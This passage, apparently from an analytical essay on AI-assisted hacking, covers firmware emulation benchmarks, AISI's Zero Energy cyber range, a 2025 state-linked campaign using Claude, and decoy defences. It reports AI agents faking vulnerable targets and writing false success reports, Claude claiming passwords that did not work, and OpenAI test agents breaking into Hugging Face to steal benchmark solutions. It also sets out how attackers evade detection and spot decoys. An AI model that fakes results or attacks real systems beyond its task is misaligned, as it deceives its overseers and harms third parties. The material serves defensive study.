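The crashes didn't expose the attackers immediately. The researcher Kevin Beaumont had put decoy machines on the internet, and these started crashing on 23 October. He recognised the cause only on 2 November, when he shared a crash record with other researchers. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) connected the record to an attempt at mass exploitation, although the record was too small to show exactly why the machine had crashed.

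Microsoft's *The new CVE 2019 0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the remote desktop service rose after the Metasploit exploit came out. Microsoft also linked the attacks to a mining campaign in September that was probably run by the same people. Failures on other people's machines therefore gave Microsoft useful data, much as failures on a connected test firewall did for Sophos.

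When the exploit didn't crash the machine, it installed the mining software. SecurityWeek reported that roughly 700,000 machines were still vulnerable, so the attackers may have considered the crashes acceptable. An attacker who wants one particular server can't move on to another if the exploit crashes it.

### Copying routers and cameras

Hardware is harder to vary than patches. Routers and cameras run firmware written for particular chips. An attacker can often download the firmware from the maker's website, but needs an emulator to run it on an ordinary computer. At startup, the firmware may look for settings in the device's permanent memory, particular network ports or a special chip. If these are missing, it may stop before starting its web server, which many attacks need.

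*FirmAE* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tried to run 1,124 firmware images (complete copies of a device's software) from routers and cameras. An earlier system, FIRMADYNE, ran 183 of them. FirmAE ran 892 by using simple rules that avoided common failures, even when those failures had different causes.

*FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) later tested FirmAE on a much larger and more varied collection of firmware, where its success rate fell to about a quarter. The paper's own system, also called FirmPilot, uses AI agents to read the log of a failed start and change the startup files, stored settings or network connections. It then restarts the firmware to see whether the change helped. It spends up to 40 minutes on each image.

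| System | Tested by | Firmware images | Copies with a working web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRMADYNE | Kim and colleagues | 1,124 | 16.3% |
| FirmAE | Kim and colleagues | 1,124 | 79.4% |
| FirmPilot | Shen and colleagues | 1,122 | 82.2% |
| FirmAE | Shen and colleagues | 10,033 | 25.5% |
| FirmPilot | Shen and colleagues | 10,033 | 52.4% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | Shen and colleagues | 10,033 | 5.4% |

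The smaller collection is nearly the same in all three tests, and FirmAE's rules suit it well, so AI had little left to improve. On the larger one, FirmPilot doubled FirmAE's rate. Claude Code did badly even though it used about 290 times as many tokens as FirmPilot. Both apparently ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the difference came mainly from FirmPilot's specialised tools and its checks after every change. A stronger model might need less help.

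These percentages measure how often a copy runs, not how well it matches a device. Shen and colleagues counted a copy as a success if its web server gave any recognisable answer, including a request for a password. FirmPilot reconstructed 198 stored settings for one Asus router. It infers such settings from the firmware's defaults and other clues, but a victim may have chosen different ones.

*FirmCure* (2026), which describes another AI-based emulation system, notes that FIRMADYNE and FirmAE replace the firmware's kernel with a prepared one. A kernel exploit that works on such a copy may therefore fail on the device, and vice versa. Custom hardware is also hard to emulate accurately.

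Imperfect copies can still be useful. When Shen and colleagues ran a standard set of known attacks against FirmPilot's 5,256 working copies, they manually confirmed 193 findings: 163 weak logins, such as default passwords, and 30 known vulnerabilities. A default password works the same way on a rough copy as on the device, while an exploit for a memory error may not. An attacker who needs a better match can buy the router, as attackers did with firewalls.

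### When the agent fakes the copy

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two tasks by asking agents to find the firmware, get it running and exploit it. The agents received only the CVE number of a vulnerability in a device such as a router or camera. Five models each attempted 30 vulnerabilities three times, for 450 runs in total.

Only 16 runs triggered the vulnerability in the real firmware, and they covered 8 of the 150 pairings of a model and a vulnerability. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in ExploitGym, succeeded on one of the 30 vulnerabilities here. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 succeeded on five, which He and colleagues attribute to its persistence in looking for firmware and its better backup plans.

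Twelve of the 16 successful runs involved two devices that were unusually easy to copy. One was a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test computer, so the agents didn't have to emulate the processor. The other ran an operating system that its maker, MikroTik, also offers for virtual machines.

In 204 runs, or 45%, the agent wrote a program that imitated the vulnerability and attacked that instead. The researchers had chosen only vulnerabilities whose firmware was publicly available, but agents often assumed that it wasn't. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent built an imitation server in 14 of the 15 runs without ever trying to download the firmware. In the remaining run, it found the firmware on Xiaomi's own download site.

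The imitations often came with plausible reports and repeatable crashes. If all 204 had ended in a claim of success, only 16 of the 220 claimed successes (7%) would have been real. An attacker who trusted these claims would use an exploit that had worked only on an invented target. In the earlier model, *F* would appear high while *t* was close to zero.

He and colleagues rejected the imitations by requiring evidence that the exploit had run against the real firmware, and an attacker's verifier could do the same. That check confirms that the agent used the right product, but someone still has to compare the copy with the live target to confirm that the version and settings match.

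### Services that never leave their provider

Outsiders can't copy some targets. The provider of a hosted service, such as webmail or online payroll, runs the program on its own computers, and customers see only its responses, with no firmware to download or device to buy. All 841 entries in CVE-GENIE's main test concerned software with public source code, so its 51% success rate doesn't apply to such services. An agent could write an imitation based on how the service behaves, but it would contain the flaws the agent imagined and probably not the provider's real ones.

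Attackers can sometimes copy parts of a hosted service. If the provider uses an open-source database or web server, attackers can run the same software on their own machines and look for flaws in it. They still have to guess the version, the settings, and what the provider's own code does with a request before passing it to that software. Stolen source code would help them work out what the provider's code does, but it might not include the settings.

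For everything else, attackers have to test on the live service, which is riskier for some flaws than for others. A web application usually keeps running after it rejects a request, and Andreucci and Castiglione's agents attacked ordinary web flaws without building a twin. An attacker can also open two accounts and try to reach one from the other without touching a real customer's data. Here *d*, the chance that an attempt ends the operation, may be small enough for patient trial and error to work. Testing a memory error is riskier, because a failed exploit can crash a service that many people use, and the attacker won't see the crash record.

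The provider receives all these attempts, as Trend Micro did when criminals checked web addresses against its ratings. The provider can also fix a flaw in a hosted service for all its customers at once, after which nobody else has the old version to practise on and no customer is still running it. An attacker who owns a firewall, by contrast, can keep the old version indefinitely, practise on it and look for organisations that haven't updated.

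## Live networks: the steps that must be tried on the real target

An exploit practised on a copy of the target's firewall gets the attacker onto the real firewall but no further. The files or machines the attacker wants are usually deeper in the network, among computers the attacker has never seen.

### The case that copying does not help enough

Suppose an intruder has taken over an accountant's computer. The accountant's password may open a file server, but the accountant may never have used that server, in which case the login would look strange. The intruder can buy the company's login-monitoring product, but not the rules its staff have added. The intruder also cannot look up whether anybody reads the alerts on a Sunday, or how quickly an administrator would disconnect a machine that behaved oddly.

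Live networks also give intruders poor feedback. An intruder learns that somebody has noticed a mistake mainly by losing access, when it is too late to correct it. An intruder who still has access can't tell which past actions came closest to raising an alarm.

Better replicas don't reduce the risk of failure in the steps that must be tried on the live network. Even if copying made exploit development free and perfectly reliable, an attacker with a 10% chance of getting through those steps would still have only a 10% chance of success.

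This is a serious argument, but it rests on two further assumptions, both of which may be false: that models work badly when they have to avoid mistakes, and that mistakes on a live network soon end the attack.

### Agents that run production systems

Heelan suggests site reliability engineering as an indicator for the first assumption that doesn't require watching hackers. Site reliability engineers maintain a company's production systems, the ones its customers are using. An agent doing this job can't try every possible fix to see what happens, because it fails for good if it deletes the production database.

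Heelan considers these problems conceptually similar to those of a hacker in somebody else's network. He thinks that if companies successfully sell agents that automate the engineers' work using general-purpose models from the leading AI companies, it becomes more likely that the same models can automate the live parts of an intrusion. When he wrote *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he knew of no company that had entirely automated the engineers' work. An agent that diagnoses a fault but waits for an engineer to approve the repair wouldn't count as full automation.

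The comparison with a company's own agent works better for competence than for stealth. That agent has passwords, documentation and backups, can ask a colleague for help and can check whether the service has recovered, and nobody is trying to catch it. A model might therefore be excellent at running servers and still be detected as an intruder. In Irregular's tests of whole attacks that require planning and recovery from failed steps, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score hardly changed.

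The indicator may also come late, because companies tolerate fewer disasters than attackers do. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake in one task out of a thousand. A company that gives it a thousand tasks a year has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, so it would be unwise to let the agent manage a database unsupervised. An intruder who needs 20 steps has a 98% chance of finishing without such a mistake. The intruder's agent would probably make more mistakes on a network it doesn't know, but models could still become good enough for many intrusions well before any company trusts them to run its systems alone.

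### A hardened network with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested the first assumption more directly. Over five months, AISI and the American security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. They did not deliberately leave a way through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

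Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with separate parts for a company's offices, management systems and research. It has a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on the machines. Each agent started on a computer connected to the network, but had no passwords for it. The agent was told only to obtain a scrambled copy of the password that controls the research part.

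GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The chance of that would be less than 5% if its true success rate were below 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that an unrelated technical problem cut one run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no publicly available model to complete the range in 2026.

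The agents had no copy of the network to practise on. They formed hypotheses about the services they found, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. A model can therefore sometimes find an attack route without rehearsing it first, which weakens the case that success always depends on a good replica.

However, the agents could experiment on the range without penalty. Its security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alerts. As in ExploitGym, a failed experiment could waste an agent's time without ending the run. AISI had acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for raising an alert, and Zero Energy added only the tools.

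Several other conditions made the task easier than AISI had planned or than a real attacker would find it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off. An error in a router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't run well on the range, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate.

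The agents' running times give a rough estimate of how much difference defenders might make. The table is based on three assumptions: defenders have the same chance of noticing the agent every hour, they remove it as soon as they notice it, and the agent works exactly as it did on the range.

| Run | Time needed | Unnoticed if hourly detection is 1% | Unnoticed if it is 5% | Unnoticed if it is 20% |
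|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 95% | 76% | 31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 86% | 45% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 65% | 11% | Under 0.1% |

The two models perform equally well on a range where nobody reacts, but at an hourly detection rate of 5%, a typical run by the faster model is four times as likely to finish. Against an attentive team, both would usually fail unless they were quieter than on the range, where they had no reason to avoid notice. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker could afford to try many companies.

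Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly says that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI reports that he expects such attacks to be detectable, but this helps only defenders who react in time. Haigh also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Many organisations have nobody who would respond to an alert within 15 hours, especially at a weekend, so the absence of a security team from the test is a weak objection in their case.

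### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers had used a model to carry out steps on live networks a year earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Heelan takes the campaign as proof that organisations are trying to automate such work. This cautious reading is probably right, since the low success rate may reflect the targets as much as the model.

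Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had, such as passwords that turned out not to work, so the attackers had to check its results. A verifier can do this on a replica at no risk, but on a live network somebody has to try the password, and monitoring systems commonly record failed logins. Because even checking a false claim may raise an alarm, it is a bigger problem for an intruder than for a researcher whose agent has faked a router.

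The campaign also got round the irreversibility objection without relying on copies, because it had other targets and losing one didn't end it. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into each organisation and the attempts are independent, thirty targets give a 96% chance of getting into at least one. This helps an attacker who would be happy with any of the thirty, but not one who needs a particular company's files.

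The attempts weren't fully independent either. They all ran through Anthropic's service, so when Anthropic recognised the campaign it could ban the accounts behind every intrusion at once.

### Thousands of failures at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, recovered a long record of what attackers did during an intrusion in July 2026. That record makes the intrusion better evidence of how quickly mistakes end a live attack than the range or the espionage campaign, neither of which settles the question.

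The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test based on ExploitGym. Hugging Face believes the agents guessed that it might host the test's reference solutions and set out to steal them, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). About 700 agents took part, according to *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam), though accounts of the incident often refer to a single agent. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes other tests in which models attacked real people and organisations. In some tests, models have acted on real systems that they mistook for simulated ones.

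Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack, and the replay that Hugging Face published with it contains 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, part of which the agents spent setting up a base on outside machines. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. In between, they collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines, the kinds of steps that Heelan had classed as hard.

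Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that most of the 17,613 actions "failed" and "went nowhere", which means at least 8,807 failures. Many of these may have been harmless, such as a request that returned nothing, and some may have happened before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even so, if each failure had independently carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the operation, the agents would have had about a 0.015% chance of getting through them all. A typical failure was clearly far less dangerous than an attempt in the first section's illustration, where one in five ended the operation.

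The agents' methods partly explain this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and control servers that moved between public services. Losing one of these did little to hinder the attackers. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* recounts that when one route failed, the agents looked for another. They also used a setting that makes a system simulate an action without carrying it out. Some live systems therefore let attackers rehearse some actions, although the request still reaches the target and may be logged.

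The agents' thousands of failed paths produced noise that hid the successful one, according to Hugging Face's explanation, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new things. The weekend may also have helped the agents, as it seems to have helped Triton's makers after their first shutdown. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

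Speed matters here in a way that the earlier model left out. Let *h* be the chance that defenders end the operation in a given hour, and *k* the number of actions the attacker takes in that hour. If *h* doesn't depend on *k*, the chance that any one action ends the operation is roughly

*d* ≈ *h* / *k*.

The agents averaged about 163 actions an hour over the four and a half days. Suppose *h* is 5% and each action has a 0.1% chance of achieving the goal. An attacker working at the agents' speed then has a 76% chance of success, given by *s* / (*s* + *d*), while a person taking ten actions an hour has a 16% chance. Each of the person's actions is just as likely to work, but the person can take far fewer before the defenders act.

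This overstates the agents' advantage if more activity makes detection more likely. If *h* rises in proportion to *k*, speed gives no advantage. Hugging Face's experience lies somewhere in between. The volume of activity hid the important events, but the company also discovered the intrusion by correlating many signals, using a language model to separate real ones from ordinary noise.

The errors helped end the attack, but only together and after several days. By then the agents had reached the challenge solutions, which were in five datasets and were the only customer content they accessed. Hugging Face afterwards closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, so an attacker who wanted to stay for months would have lost all access. An attacker who needs to steal a file once can make many more mistakes and still succeed than one who needs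 to keep reading someone's mail.

Defenders can also get faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. If defenders can do similar analysis during an attack, they will learn more from each failed action.

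### Sending the attacker to a false copy

Defenders can also use copies. In a November 2026 experiment described in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), Roh, Ryu and colleagues secretly moved attackers from a web application to a replica and let them break into the replica instead.

Before any attack, an AI agent reads the application's code and settings, tries out a test copy and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. A second agent designs lures, such as fake pages and fake passwords that no honest visitor would use. Preparing each application took a median of 7 to 16 minutes and cost about $2.

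A router then monitors each visitor's requests. Some suspicious requests only raise its alert level, but it marks a visitor as a confirmed attacker if they open a decoy, use a fake password or attack one of the predicted places. From that request onwards, the router sends all the visitor's requests to the shadow instead of the real application, and it never moves the visitor back. The shadow is a clone of the application with its own network, storage and fake secrets.

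Roh and colleagues tested this against two attackers. One was an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and the other was ARTEX, a publicly released multi-agent attack system running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies had used ARTEX in real intrusions within weeks of its release. The attackers knew neither the application nor its vulnerability, and an automatic grader checked whether they had done something forbidden, such as reading a secret file. The table shows how many tasks they succeeded on.

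| Attacker | Tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with decoys | Only the shadow compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

None of ARTEX's recorded runs with decoys compromised the real target, but nine of its 40 tasks in the second row had no valid run with decoys, mostly because the agents had used a forbidden web tool. On the tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without decoys, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6% with them.

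ARTEX developed working exploits nearly as often as before, but with the decoys in place, all 26 of its successes were on the shadow. An earlier system, AgentTrap, put decoys beside a vulnerable page but left the page reachable, and it lowered the success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Moving the attacker to the shadow seems to work much better than relying on it to choose a decoy, although nobody has compared the two systems on the same tasks.

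A false copy makes the attacker's verifier unreliable. An exploit that runs and returns a secret would normally prove success, but here the defender had supplied both the program and the secret. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. These figures include a second version of the defence, which had extra rules and a model that added new lures during the attack. In 20 of the 30, ARTEX had no working exploit, and in five it had correctly identified another item as a decoy in the same report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so a more careful attacker may be harder to fool, even if the router still keeps it away from the real application.

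Each result comes from only one run per task, and the experiment didn't compare the defence with simply blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the applications just as well. The first 40 tasks with Opus 4.8 were also the ones on which the researchers had developed the defence. The router never classified an automated visitor that followed links as an attacker, but that visitor didn't log in, upload files or do most of the other things customers do. A customer misclassified as an attacker would be stuck in a fake application.

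Real attackers could also change their address. In the experiment, each attacker used a single connection, so the router could always identify it. The agents at Hugging Face worked from many temporary machines, and a router that treated each machine as a new visitor would have had to detect the agents again each time. An attacker might also recognise the shadow. In seven runs, an attacker that could run code saw machine names that differed from those of the real application.

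The defence worked partly because the attackers had to search on the live target. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests and less than half a minute, while ARTEX was still exploring. Catching it this early mattered because the first agent had listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. On six of the tasks where ARTEX could break in without the defence, the list had missed that part, and the router caught ARTEX only because it opened a decoy or attacked something else first. In one case, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 useless requests before doing so.

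An attacker who arrived with a finished exploit wouldn't need to look around. If the exploit targeted a place on the list, the router would divert it on the first request. Otherwise, it could reach the real application before the router had confirmed anything. Roh and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, but if anyone can download the application, the attacker could write the exploit on a private copy first. If a company wrote the application for itself and never released it, the attacker would have to search on the live system, among the decoys.
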